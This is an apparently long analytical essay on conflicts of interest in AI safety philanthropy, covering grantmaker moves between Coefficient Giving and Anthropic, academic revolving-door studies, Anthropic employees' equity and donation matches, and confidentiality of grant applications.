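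At least one of Coefficient's grantees publishes material that is uncomfortable for both Coefficient and Anthropic. In March 2026, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and raised doubts about nonprofits that take money from Anthropic's staff. In its 2026 appeal for new grantmakers, Coefficient also listed projects it wanted started, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors and technology for verifying agreements. A scorecard could embarrass Anthropic, and verification technology would make an international limit on AI easier to enforce.

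The case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is less reassuring, because Todd named it among the organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But Todd grouped it with the online forum LessWrong as part of the "rationalist" community of people interested in improving their reasoning. That suggests Good Ventures was distancing itself from that community, regardless of its view on a halt.

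This evidence counts against a blanket refusal to fund Anthropic's critics or work that could support binding limits. It can't rule out a milder bias, because a list of grants omits failed applications. For example, funding ten critics would look generous if 12 had applied but suspicious if 200 had. The public list also omits some successful applicants. Manifund used Coefficient's public grants in its overview of AI safety funders and could not say how much the nonpublic ones added.

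### Too few people to assess the applications

Staff moves can change what gets funded even if nobody is biased, because a funder that loses a grantmaker has less time to assess proposals. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had only three grantmakers in 2025, according to its late-2025 hiring notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million per grantmaker.

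If one of the three had left, the team would have lost a third of its capacity but probably less than a third of its grants by value, because the other two would have taken over the largest ones first. Redwood Research's $36 million grant was equal to about a quarter of the team's total for the year, and someone would surely have made time for it. A $60,000 request from an unknown researcher can take nearly as much work to assess and is much easier to postpone. A departure would therefore hurt new and unusual projects most, and a larger share of the money would go to organisations the funder already knew.

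The team was already turning away work for lack of time. In the same notice, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, and that with more staff it might keep its call for proposals open longer, perhaps permanently. Its AI teams have since put more effort into finding founders for projects that nobody has proposed. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted than reviewing applications, and Coefficient closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

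Replacing someone takes months. In that hiring round, applications closed on 24 November and Coefficient hoped to make offers in February. A six-month vacancy, which allows time to advertise the post and for the recruit to start, would correspond to about $23 million of grants at the 2025 average. The vacancy could last longer, since Coefficient says it routinely hires fewer people than it planned.

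Coefficient thinks the grants it misses are good ones. Julian Hazell, who works there, says the technical team's headcount tripled in about a year and its grants grew almost as much, while impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the new staff had been funding weaker work, average impact should have fallen. But this is Coefficient's assessment of its own grants, and most of the research was too recent for anyone to know how useful it would be.

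A commenter on the 2026 appeal, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage was so severe. The commenter could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and noted that the fund's temporary staff allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. A Coefficient manager replied that some groups had room for more money because they wanted other donors, or because Coefficient had funded them recently and couldn't reassess everyone every few months, while others were waiting for someone to become available. The manager added that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and starting projects. A funder probably can give more to well-known groups quickly, as the commenter suggests, but that wouldn't help an applicant nobody has had time to assess.

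Few people elsewhere could fill the gap. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. By that estimate, each person who leaves the work reduces the world's capacity by roughly 2% to 3%, wherever they go next. Longview Philanthropy, one of the larger donor advisers in the field, had six AI grantmakers in November 2025.

The public record suggests that moves to AI companies have caused little of this shortage so far. Karnofsky had largely stopped assessing grants by the time he left, and Cotra, who left the technical team more recently, went to METR rather than an AI company. Aidan Ewart's arrival from Anthropic would have increased the team's capacity by a third if the other three were still there.

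### Analysts and patent examiners

Researchers have studied job moves in other professions using far more data than could be collected in philanthropy. Some of the closest parallels come from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Analysts at these agencies sometimes leave to work for companies they have rated.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found in *Revolving doors on Wall Street* that, before they left, those analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. The paper found no sign of inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies, which makes general optimism a poor explanation. Market measures of the hiring companies' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

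A grantmaker who assessed a grant to a future employer would be in much the same position as these analysts. That is now rare, because AI companies don't depend on grants. More often, a grantmaker would be assessing a company's critic or an outside group that tests its models. The temptation to please a future employer is similar, but the favour is less direct and the company is less likely to hear of it.

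Favouritism can extend beyond the eventual employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent office study, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined more than a million applications and found that examiners who later left for a firm granted 6% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district. They also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference, so fondness for a familiar place probably doesn't explain the pattern.

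Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations. This study is the most worrying for philanthropy because it suggests that people can favour a whole group of possible employers before they have a job offer.

Junior patent examiners have a lot of discretion, since their supervisors must review their decisions but are usually too busy to do more than approve them. Coefficient's managers may scrutinise grants more closely, but Coefficient expects to rely heavily on each grantmaker's own views about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas. A small bias in an examiner's or a grantmaker's decisions could therefore survive review.

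Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that officials should be banned from changing jobs. A ban could deter talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. They could not weigh these benefits against the bias with their data. They also stress that leniency doesn't require a secret agreement, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

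### Evidence that job prospects improve the work

Other researchers have found that the hope of a future job can make people better at their current one. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities backed by pools of loans and other assets. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections a separate Moody's team later made to the ratings. Just over a quarter of the analysts went on to join prestigious investment banks that sold products Moody's rated.

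The banks tended to hire accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points (78%) more likely to get a bank job. The prospect of being hired also seemed to improve analysts' work. Kempf looked at times when banks suddenly had more vacancies, and at times when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year left for banks. She used each to estimate the effect of better chances of a bank job, and found that a one-standard-deviation improvement made analysts' ratings 38% to 44% more accurate.

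Even so, Kempf found some favouritism. Being optimistic about a particular bank's products made an analyst more likely to get a job there, though being optimistic in general didn't help. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, she argues that the damage is limited because few analysts rate a future employer shortly before they move.

The improvement in accuracy probably wouldn't carry over well to philanthropy, because an AI company can't easily tell whether a grantmaker funded the right research, whereas a bank can check whether an analyst's past ratings were right. Karnofsky said that even inside Open Philanthropy, people mostly had to rely on opinion to judge whether a colleague had done well. If companies can't observe good grantmaking, a grantmaker who wants to impress them has more reason to publish clever technical writing or get to know their researchers.

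deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the laws on financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later joined private law firms. If they had been trying to please the firms that defend companies against the commission, they should have been lenient.

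On average they were tougher. The difference was clearest among lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending such cases. Compared with a typical firm on this measure, a firm at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. Some outcomes showed signs of leniency among specialists based in Washington, and among those whose new firms employed many of the commission's former lawyers.

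A law firm has a use for a lawyer who knows how to win against its clients. An AI company might want a grantmaker who has funded the best tests of its models, since that person would know where the models are likely to fail. The company would have less use for someone skilled at funding campaigns to restrict it. The prospect of such a job might therefore lead grantmakers to make better technical grants but give less support to regulation.

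The study covers only cases the commission brought, because the commission doesn't publish the investigations its lawyers dropped. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop quietly, and found no difference in outcomes. This problem is worse in philanthropy. A grantmaker who wants to avoid trouble can decline to look into a proposal at all, and there are no court records or newspaper reports of the applicants who never heard back.

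deHaan and colleagues also examined moves in the other direction. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, those who had come from private law firms got much the same results as everyone else. This is mildly reassuring about funders that recruit from AI companies. However, those lawyers were bringing cases against companies accused of misleading accounts, not against the law firms they had left. A former AI company employee may have to assess work that criticises the old employer directly.

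Kempf (2017), in an earlier version of *The Job Rating Game*, offered a way to reconcile the findings. Studies of how people treated the organisation that later hired them tend to find favouritism, as with the analysts and patent examiners. Studies of people's work in general, such as the one of the commission's lawyers, tend to find that those who leave were as good as their colleagues or better. Both can be true of the same person. A grantmaker hoping to join Anthropic might make excellent grants for research on biological threats and still be too quick to dismiss a proposal to audit Anthropic. Average grant quality would hide this bias, so a useful test has to focus on applications that could affect a possible employer.

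### How a funder could test for bias

A funder could check for bias by having old applications reviewed again. It would choose some that threatened an AI company's interests, such as proposals to test its models or campaign for limits on them, and others of similar size and quality that did not. Reviewers with no ties to any AI company would score them all without knowing the original decision or who made it. If grantmakers with company ties had judged the threatening proposals more harshly than the reviewers did, but not the others, that would be evidence of bias.

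Both comparisons are necessary. A grantmaker who rejected more of everything might just have high standards. If all the grantmakers, including those with no ties, were harsher than the reviewers on proposals that threatened a company, the likelier cause would be an outlook they shared, or something they knew that the reviewers didn't.

AI safety is a small field, so reviewers would recognise many applicants even without their names. They would also know how the research had turned out, unless the funder picked recent applications or projects that never went ahead. The test could include only people who had submitted something in writing, so it would miss those who gave up after a discouraging phone call. At one day each, reviewing 100 applications would take one person nearly half a working year. The funder could pay academics from outside the field to do much of this, which would save the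 grantmakers time and make the reviewers more independent.

The small number of moves is a greater difficulty. Suppose a funder normally approves 30% of applications, and ties to a company reduce this to 20% for the company's critics. A researcher would need about 290 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 20 in each group, the researcher would be likely to detect a drop only if approvals had fallen to almost zero. Detecting an effect the size of the one at the patent office, where examiners granted about 15% more patents to future employers, would take more than 1,500 applications in each group.

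The public record contains only two cases, Karnofsky and Olsson. Even if each had handled hundreds of relevant applications, a researcher could not separate the effect of a future job from their personal tastes, so a finding of either no bias or strong bias would mean very little.

Funders could get more data by studying everyone who has a tie, such as a friendship or a former job, instead of only those who left. Coefficient's internal lists of conflicts of interest already contain much of this information. Funders could also pool their applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses panels, so it may already have several people's opinions of the same proposal.

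Researchers could run an experiment instead of waiting for more people to change jobs. They could ask 30 grantmakers from several funders to score 20 proposals each, telling them that the proposals were invented. Each proposal would have two versions, identical except that one would examine Anthropic's models and the other Google DeepMind's, and each grantmaker would see one version, chosen at random. The researchers could then use the 600 scores to check whether people with friends or former colleagues at Anthropic were harder on the proposals that named it. Because the grantmakers would know they were being observed, the experiment would be better at revealing habits of judgement than deliberate favours to a future employer.

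## How company shares and staff donations affect judgement

Anyone who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to want it to do well. This interest is easier to measure than friendships or hopes of a job, because shares have a price. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and that they closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Most of the money its staff plan to give away is still in those shares.

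### How staff become donors

AI companies usually pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn by staying for a set time. Anthropic's staff can pledge some of their equity to charity, and the company matches the donation with its own shares. It adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each one pledged by newer staff. According to an employee's comment on Carlsmith's post about joining the company, relatively early staff get the match on up to half of their equity, and later staff on up to a quarter. Roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

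Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense connected with this giving. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company pays the match in Class N shares. These have the same rights as ordinary shares, except that they carry almost no votes and generally convert to ordinary shares when an outsider buys them (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). A charity that holds them will gain or lose with the company but have almost no say in how it is run.

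Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy. American law doesn't require a fund to pay out a minimum amount each year, so a research group could wait years for money that already counts as donated for tax purposes.

Little of this money is available yet. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the flotation, though that restriction could end sooner, once the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders' restrictions last up to a year, though some of their shares could be released after about 180 days.

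TechCrunch, a technology news site, used a price of roughly $95 a share to estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would attract about $53 billion from the match. At $87.64 a share, the pledges would be worth about $21 billion and the match about $49 billion. At either price, the match averages about 2.3 shares for each one pledged. If every pledge attracts one of the two published rates, roughly two-thirds of the pledged value must come from longer-serving staff, who get three for one. The biggest donors will mostly be people who have spent years at Anthropic, which matters if critics are right that a workplace gradually shapes people's views.

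Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. By contrast, an employee commenting under Carlsmith's post described a pledge of half their equity as legally binding.

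Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share, into its Public Benefit Fund. Staff don't choose where that money goes, and the company says it will not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

Nobody knows how much of the staff's money will go to AI safety. If donors gave away a tenth of their $70 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $700 million a year from them. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams expected to direct roughly $1 billion in 2026, only part of it for AI. Even if Anthropic's staff gave only a modest share of their donations to AI safety, they would be among the field's biggest donors.

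### What a fall in the share price costs

Staff who give shares away may still have a conflict of interest, because a donation match can increase the amount of money that depends on the share price.

Suppose an early employee has equity worth 100 units and pledges 50 to charity. The match adds 150, and she keeps 50. A later employee with the same equity pledges 25, the match adds 25, and he keeps 75.

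| | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|
| Shares kept | 50 | 75 |
| Shares pledged (the most the match covers) | 50 | 25 |
| Shares added by the match | 150 | 25 |
| Total for charity | 200 | 50 |
| Employee's loss if the price falls 10% | 5 | 7.5 |
| Charities' loss if the price falls 10% | 20 | 5 |

If the early employee had kept all her shares, a 10% fall would have cost her 10 units. Because she pledged half, she would lose only 5, but her charities would lose 20. The pledge makes her care less about the share price only if she values a unit for charity at less than a quarter of a unit for herself. For the later employee, the threshold is a half. People who volunteer to give away as much as the match allows probably value charity more than that.

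The charities' exposure ends when they, or the donor-advised fund, sell the shares. The restrictions on selling make this impossible for most staff until the spring. Even then, a donor who expects the price to rise may prefer to wait.

An Anthropic employee wrote under Carlsmith's post that many colleagues who could sell some shares before the flotation had probably used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Because of the tax rules, this could greatly increase how much they could later donate if the shares kept rising. It also made their future giving more dependent on Anthropic's success.

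The match also affects which work people fund. It applies only to gifts to charities, and American law bars charities from campaigning in elections and limits their lobbying. If an early employee pledges one share, charities receive four. If she sells the share and gives the proceeds to a political group, the group receives the value of one share at most. To choose the political group, she would have to think its work was more than four times as valuable per dollar, even before considering tax. The match therefore favours research and education over campaigns for binding limits on AI, even if nobody at Anthropic objects to such campaigns. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity wondered whether the pledge had been a mistake, because political donations might have been worth more.

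### The dispute over Carlsmith's equity

Soon after Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. The commenter thought that anyone working on Claude's guiding document should not stand to lose a huge sum if they conclude that a model is unsafe to train further or release. Ideally, people who influence risk assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies, but they have much more power over their own employer's value.

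Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. If Anthropic chose safety over profit, its shareholders could lose money, and they could lose a lot if it dropped out of the race to build more powerful AI. This could bias people's judgement. It could also lead someone to choose what was good for them but bad for the world, even if their judgement was sound. He said the problem extends beyond safety staff and is greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence.

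Even so, he decided to accept the equity for now, partly because he could give the money away. He guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that Anthropic's staff had not all refused shares, though this depended on how much they donated and to what. He also gave weight to his own interests, including financial security, the freedom to change jobs or pay for his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. He planned to keep thinking about it, and might give up the shares if his influence at the company grew.

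Carlsmith openly says he wants some of the money for himself, which makes his explanation more believable. But this doesn't answer the commenter's objection about whether someone with shares can judge fairly. His plan to reconsider later also has a weakness, because by then he might own more shares, and they might be worth far more.

He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. A company could pay all its staff in cash, or only its safety staff, while keeping their total pay the same. If safety staff refused equity, they would take a large pay cut and their colleagues wouldn't, so some good researchers might choose to work on making models more powerful instead. This is a strong objection to leaving the matter to individual conscience, but it doesn't apply to paying safety staff the same amount in cash, which Anthropic could afford to do.

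An Anthropic employee who owns shares defended accepting them on different grounds. The employee had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. The employee also claimed that people's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does, and suggested that even choosing to live in Berkeley rather than San Francisco could easily have ten times as much effect as equity.

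The employee also argued that someone who gave up all their equity would still want Anthropic to succeed, because their colleagues together own far more shares than any one person does and many want to donate to the same causes. The employee estimated that 99% of the original incentive would remain.

Someone whose pledge and match came to $10 million would account for about one seven-thousandth of the $70 billion that the whole staff's pledges and matches are worth. Refusing equity would therefore do almost nothing to reduce an employee's wish to see the shared causes funded. It would still remove their personal gain, which is the part outsiders can see most easily and the part most likely to matter to an employee with a mortgage to pay.

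Other commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the shares is poor evidence of being unaffected by them. The employee accepted that readers had reason to doubt the claim, and listed other pressures that seemed stronger, such as having a secure, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. Another commenter agreed that friends and colleagues might be the bigger problem, but thought this was a reason to both refuse equity and plan how to resist the social pressure.

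One large bias in someone's judgement doesn't seem to justify accepting a smaller one, especially when the smaller one is easier to remove. An employee can refuse shares by signing a form, but can't avoid hearing colleagues' opinions.

The best argument for keeping the shares came from a commenter, who suggested that someone calling for a costly safety measure might be more convincing to colleagues if they stood to lose money too. The commenter thought this would fail outside the company, where many people already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The Anthropic employee conceded that Carlsmith had a stronger case than most for refusing equity, because it might one day be important for him to be visibly free of conflicts. A company's internal critics and its public spokespeople may therefore need different rules.

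### Karnofsky's answer about his wife's shares

Karnofsky had faced a similar question in April 2024 about the shares owned by his wife, Daniela Amodei. He answered in part that the shares carried important votes, and that his marriage would leave him with a conflict either way.

He offered two other reassurances in the discussion under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed nearly everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares if it affected them at all. He did not expect everyone to find this convincing. Another commenter quoted his earlier disclosure that he also had a financial interest in OpenAI through his wife.

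In 2024, keeping control of the company was a reason for Anthropic's founders to keep their equity. Anthropic's stock market debut has made that reason much weaker. Through a company they own together, the founders now hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Anthropic explained in its filing that this share has no economic value. Amodei and the other founders can therefore give away their ordinary shares without losing that voting power. They must still wait for the restrictions on selling to end.

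Karnofsky's point about his marriage still holds, because his wife would remain the company's president even if she gave away every share. The 80% pledge reduces what the couple could gain personally, but it doesn't end their interest in the share price. If the founders' holdings are about equal, each owns roughly $20 billion in shares at the flotation price and has pledged to give away $16 billion of that. A 10% fall would cost each founder $400 million and the causes they plan to support $1.6 billion.

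### Experiments on paid auditors

The Anthropic employee's claim that surroundings matter more than money fits research on auditors, who are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of accounting. Some imagined that the company had hired them, while others imagined working for a different firm that did business with it. Auditors in the first group were about 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules.

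Thinking of themselves as being on the company's side was enough to affect these auditors' judgement. They had no shares in the company and no fee to lose, because the company and the job were imaginary.

In a related experiment, students estimated the value of a fictional business while acting as auditor for either its buyer or its seller. They then gave private estimates, with a possible bonus for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave higher values than the buyers' auditors. The students seem to have believed their own biased figures, since they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

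The experiments support the employee's view that affiliation can bias people even without equity. But they undermine the employee's other argument, because people don't notice this kind of bias. An employee who sincerely reports never thinking about their shares or their loyalty to colleagues may still be biased by both.

In the jar experiment by Cain and his colleagues, by contrast, money changed what advisers with an undisclosed conflict told other people much more than what they believed. These advisers earned more when other people guessed too high, and they inflated their suggestions. Their private estimates, however, were close to what advisers with no conflict suggested.

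An Anthropic employee with shares could be tempted to slant what they say, and could also have absorbed beliefs from working there. Paying safety staff in cash rather than shares would reduce the temptation but do little about the beliefs. Addressing those would require outside reviewers.

None of these experiments measured which influence is stronger, so they can't support the employee's estimate that a choice of city matters ten times as much. They also involved small sums and lasted minutes or hours, which is very different from the situation of someone whose shares could pay for a house and whose friends all work in the same building.

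Anthropic could survey its own staff to test whether shares affect their judgement. At some point it cut its donation match from three-to-one on half of an employee's equity to one-to-one on a quarter. People hired just before and just after that change should be similar and have worked in much the same surroundings, but the older match can send up to four times as much to charity for the same equity. If the share price biases judgement through donations, staff with the older match should be more reluctant to support expensive safety measures. If both groups answer alike, the employee's view would look stronger, at least for the charitable part of the interest. Anthropic would have to run the survey itself, because outsiders don't know who was hired under which terms.

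### What donor advisers stand to gain

Few new donors will have time to investigate hundreds of charities, so many will turn to a donor adviser such as Coefficient Giving. Transformer also named Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as likely to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. An adviser can reduce the influence of company shares on grants, because its staff may own none and can choose recipients the donor has never heard of. Coefficient's grantmakers also follow rules on conflicts of interest, while an employee who gives directly is not accountable to anyone.

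But advisers compete for these donors. If a grantmaker at Coefficient or Longview recommended a large grant to a group that wanted to shut Anthropic down, some Anthropic employees might take their money to another adviser. The adviser's leaders could anticipate this without any donor complaining, just as patent examiners seem to have favoured firms that might one day hire them.

In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, explaining that it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", as Pollard reported. Berger said that month that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends, though he did not expect it to dominate. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and said that it and the OpenAI Foundation were likely to handle most of the new giving.

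The larger commitment shows that a funder can come to depend on donations before they arrive. If Anthropic's share price collapsed in 2027, Coefficient might have to cut its plans even if no Anthropic employee had yet given it any money. The commitment doesn't show any bias about AI, because GiveWell mostly funds global health.

In 2022, groups linked to effective altruism lost promised grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have committed fraud. Anthropic's shares represent a real business, so nobody is likely to demand donations back. But a charity that hires staff because of a pledge can still find itself unable to pay them if the money doesn't arrive.

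An adviser could limit the pressure by asking donors to commit cash for several years and to accept the adviser's choices in advance. Pooled funds also help, because a donor who dislikes one grant can't easily withdraw from that grant alone. Both measures work better once donors have sold their shares, so advisers have a reason to encourage them to sell early.

### The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

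Coefficient's main donors also have a financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz invested early and served as a board observer, a role that allows someone to attend meetings but not vote. Bass (2026) claimed in a widely shared social media post that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, owned more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares. According to Bass, the shares had been worth $500 million in early 2025 and had come to make up most of the foundation's investments.

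The best public evidence confirms only part of this. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy About* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 19 November 2026 that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the newspaper that they did this to avoid personally profiting from selling the shares. He declined to name the nonprofit. The Times valued the stake at billions of dollars.

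Good Ventures is an obvious candidate, but nobody involved has confirmed it, and the couple could have used another organisation. The $7 billion figure is also unconfirmed. American private foundations must report their investments in their annual tax returns, so if Good Ventures received the shares and kept them, its 2025 return should show them. If the shares went to another type of nonprofit, its return might show much less.

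If the nonprofit's money will fund grants that Coefficient recommends, then Coefficient's future budget depends partly on Anthropic's share price, whichever organisation holds the stake. If Bass's figure of about $7.7 billion were right, a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the stake's value by $770 million, more than a third of the $2 billion that Coefficient was on track to give away in 2026. The couple can no longer profit personally from the shares they gave up, but their philanthropy is still exposed to the share price, like that of an employee who has pledged to donate shares.

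Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading AI company should slow down. This is some evidence that his investment doesn't bias him, though criticising a company in a newspaper is unlikely to move its share price. Large grants to groups whose work could delay Anthropic's models would be stronger evidence, because they would cost him more.

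Bass went much further and argued that METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so this is wrong in any ordinary sense. Bass reasoned that METR's funders depend on Good Ventures, which depends on Anthropic's shares. Even if Good Ventures does own the stake, the chain is long, and each funder in it may have other sources of money. A fall in Anthropic's share price would affect METR far less directly than it would affect a group that depends on employees' donations.

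Moskovitz and Tuna could settle much of this by naming the nonprofit, disclosing the size of the stake and publishing a timetable for selling it. A fixed timetable would also protect them from suspicion that they sold or kept shares because of something they knew about the company.

### Donations to Anthropic's outside reviewers

The conflict is most direct when staff give to the groups that check their employer's work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it leaves open whether they may depend on its staff for donations.

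Transformer reported that Karnofsky expected such donations could be large, because many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community". He deserves credit for drawing attention to a gap in a policy he had helped write.

A reviewer might own no Anthropic shares but get $4 million of its $10 million annual budget from Anthropic's staff. Suppose it reports a serious flaw in a new model, and the share price falls by 10%. If the donors cut their giving in proportion, the reviewer would lose $400,000, which it could probably survive. If half of the donations stopped because people thought the report was unfair, it would lose $2 million and might have to dismiss a fifth of its own employees.

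The reviewer therefore has more to fear from annoying its donors than from a fall in the share price, and a rule that only forbids owning shares would not address this larger risk. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that they will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is subject to some form of accountability.

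A reviewer can't know in advance how donors who work at Anthropic will react to a harsh report, and that uncertainty alone could make the reviewer cautious. The donors might welcome the report. Some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may give to reviewers so that somebody will catch the company's mistakes.

Anthropic could count donations from its staff as a financial interest once they exceed perhaps 5% of a reviewer's income. The rule would have to cover gifts through donor-advised funds, which can hide the donor's name, and through pooled funds, which mix many people's money. A reviewer would have to ask those funds how much came from Anthropic employees, and some funds might not know or might refuse to answer.

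Few groups can review the safety of the most advanced models, and Anthropic's staff are among the people most willing to fund them. If other donors did not replace the money, a strict limit on staff donations could leave Anthropic's independent reviewers too small to review its models adequately.

Staff who want to fund a reviewer could instead give it several years' budget at once, in cash, through a fund whose trustees have no ties to the company. The reviewer could then publish a damaging report in its second year without losing that year's or the next year's income. It would still have to think about renewal as the grant ran out, so the trustees would need to decide on renewal before they knew what the next review had found.

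## What information travels with the people who move

Grantmakers learn a lot about the groups they fund, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A group that reviews an AI company can be at a disadvantage if someone at the company has read its grant applications, even if its funding is secure. People who move from AI companies to funders also bring useful knowledge, including things they have promised to keep secret.

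### What grantmakers know about the groups they fund

Applicants tell funders things they would not tell a company they planned to criticise. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Coefficient Giving collects budgets, research proposals and written reports on earlier grants. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also asked applicants to identify the main ways their projects could fail. A grantmaker who wants to pursue a grant then writes up their own thoughts on it for a group of reviewers.

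Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models tells its grantmaker that it has five months of funding left, that its best engineer is unhappy and that one of its tests is unreliable. The grantmaker then joins a company whose models the nonprofit tests. If the grantmaker shared this information, the company could offer the engineer a job, delay giving the nonprofit access to its models until the funding ran out, or respond to a critical report by attacking the unreliable test.

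The former grantmaker could help the company without meaning to. If a colleague asks whether the nonprofit's findings are reliable, an honest answer will draw on everything the former grantmaker knows, and few people remember whether they learned a fact from a confidential file or a chat at a conference.

Rejected proposals are sensitive because outsiders usually don't know they exist. A company that learned a funder had turned down one of its critics three times could use this to discredit the critic. It could also build a new safety technique from a proposal that nobody would fund, which would deny the applicant credit but might make AI safer.

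Companies probably gain most from knowing who the promising researchers are. A grantmaker who headhunts founders for new projects may know the strengths of dozens of people who have never applied to an AI company. A former grantmaker who mentions three of them to a recruiter has done nothing obviously wrong, and the researchers may welcome the offers. But the funder sought those people out to work independently of the companies.

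Some of this knowledge, such as a nonprofit's bank balance, is of little use after a year, but an opinion of someone's talent can stay useful for much longer.

How much information people take with them also depends on their old job. Karnofsky and Olsson had both worked on AI safety grants, so they could have known a good deal about applicants. Carlsmith probably took less confidential information, because his team at Open Philanthropy published much of its work so that thoughtful people who didn't trust its staff could follow its reasoning about AI.

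No public account of these moves describes anyone using a grantee's confidential information to help an AI company. This is only mildly reassuring, because a nonprofit that lost an engineer to a company would rarely find out who had recommended that engineer.

### What funders tell applicants

Coefficient's public documents don't explain what happens to this knowledge when staff leave. Its privacy policy says applicants' information may be shared with affiliates, funding partners, grantees and suppliers, among others, but doesn't mention former employees. The public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy doesn't cover what departing staff may take with them either.

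Coefficient's employment contracts probably include a duty of confidentiality, as many contracts do. But Coefficient's aren't public, so grant applicants can't tell how long the duty lasts, or whether it bars people from using information or only from repeating it. A former grantmaker could keep a nonprofit's weakness secret and still use it to help a company plan.

Applicants have some control over who reads their proposals. Open Philanthropy shared applications with its staff and a few outside advisers by default, but applicants could ask it to keep particular information to staff, according to *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*. In the AI governance call, applicants could choose whether other funders saw their materials, but had to agree that outside advisers might see them.

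Neither document rules out advisers who work at AI companies. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy while he was at OpenAI, so a company employee could plausibly see an application without anyone changing jobs. The governance call invited proposals for "red lines" in AI development and for independent audits of companies. Company staff could give expert opinions on these, but their employers would also benefit from seeing the proposals early.

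Funders have good reasons to keep some information private. Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of Transparency* explains that the funder doesn't want grantees to face significant risks from working with it, since that could drive good organisations away. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving publishes the vast majority of its grants but withholds a few whose publication could endanger the grantee or make its work much less effective.

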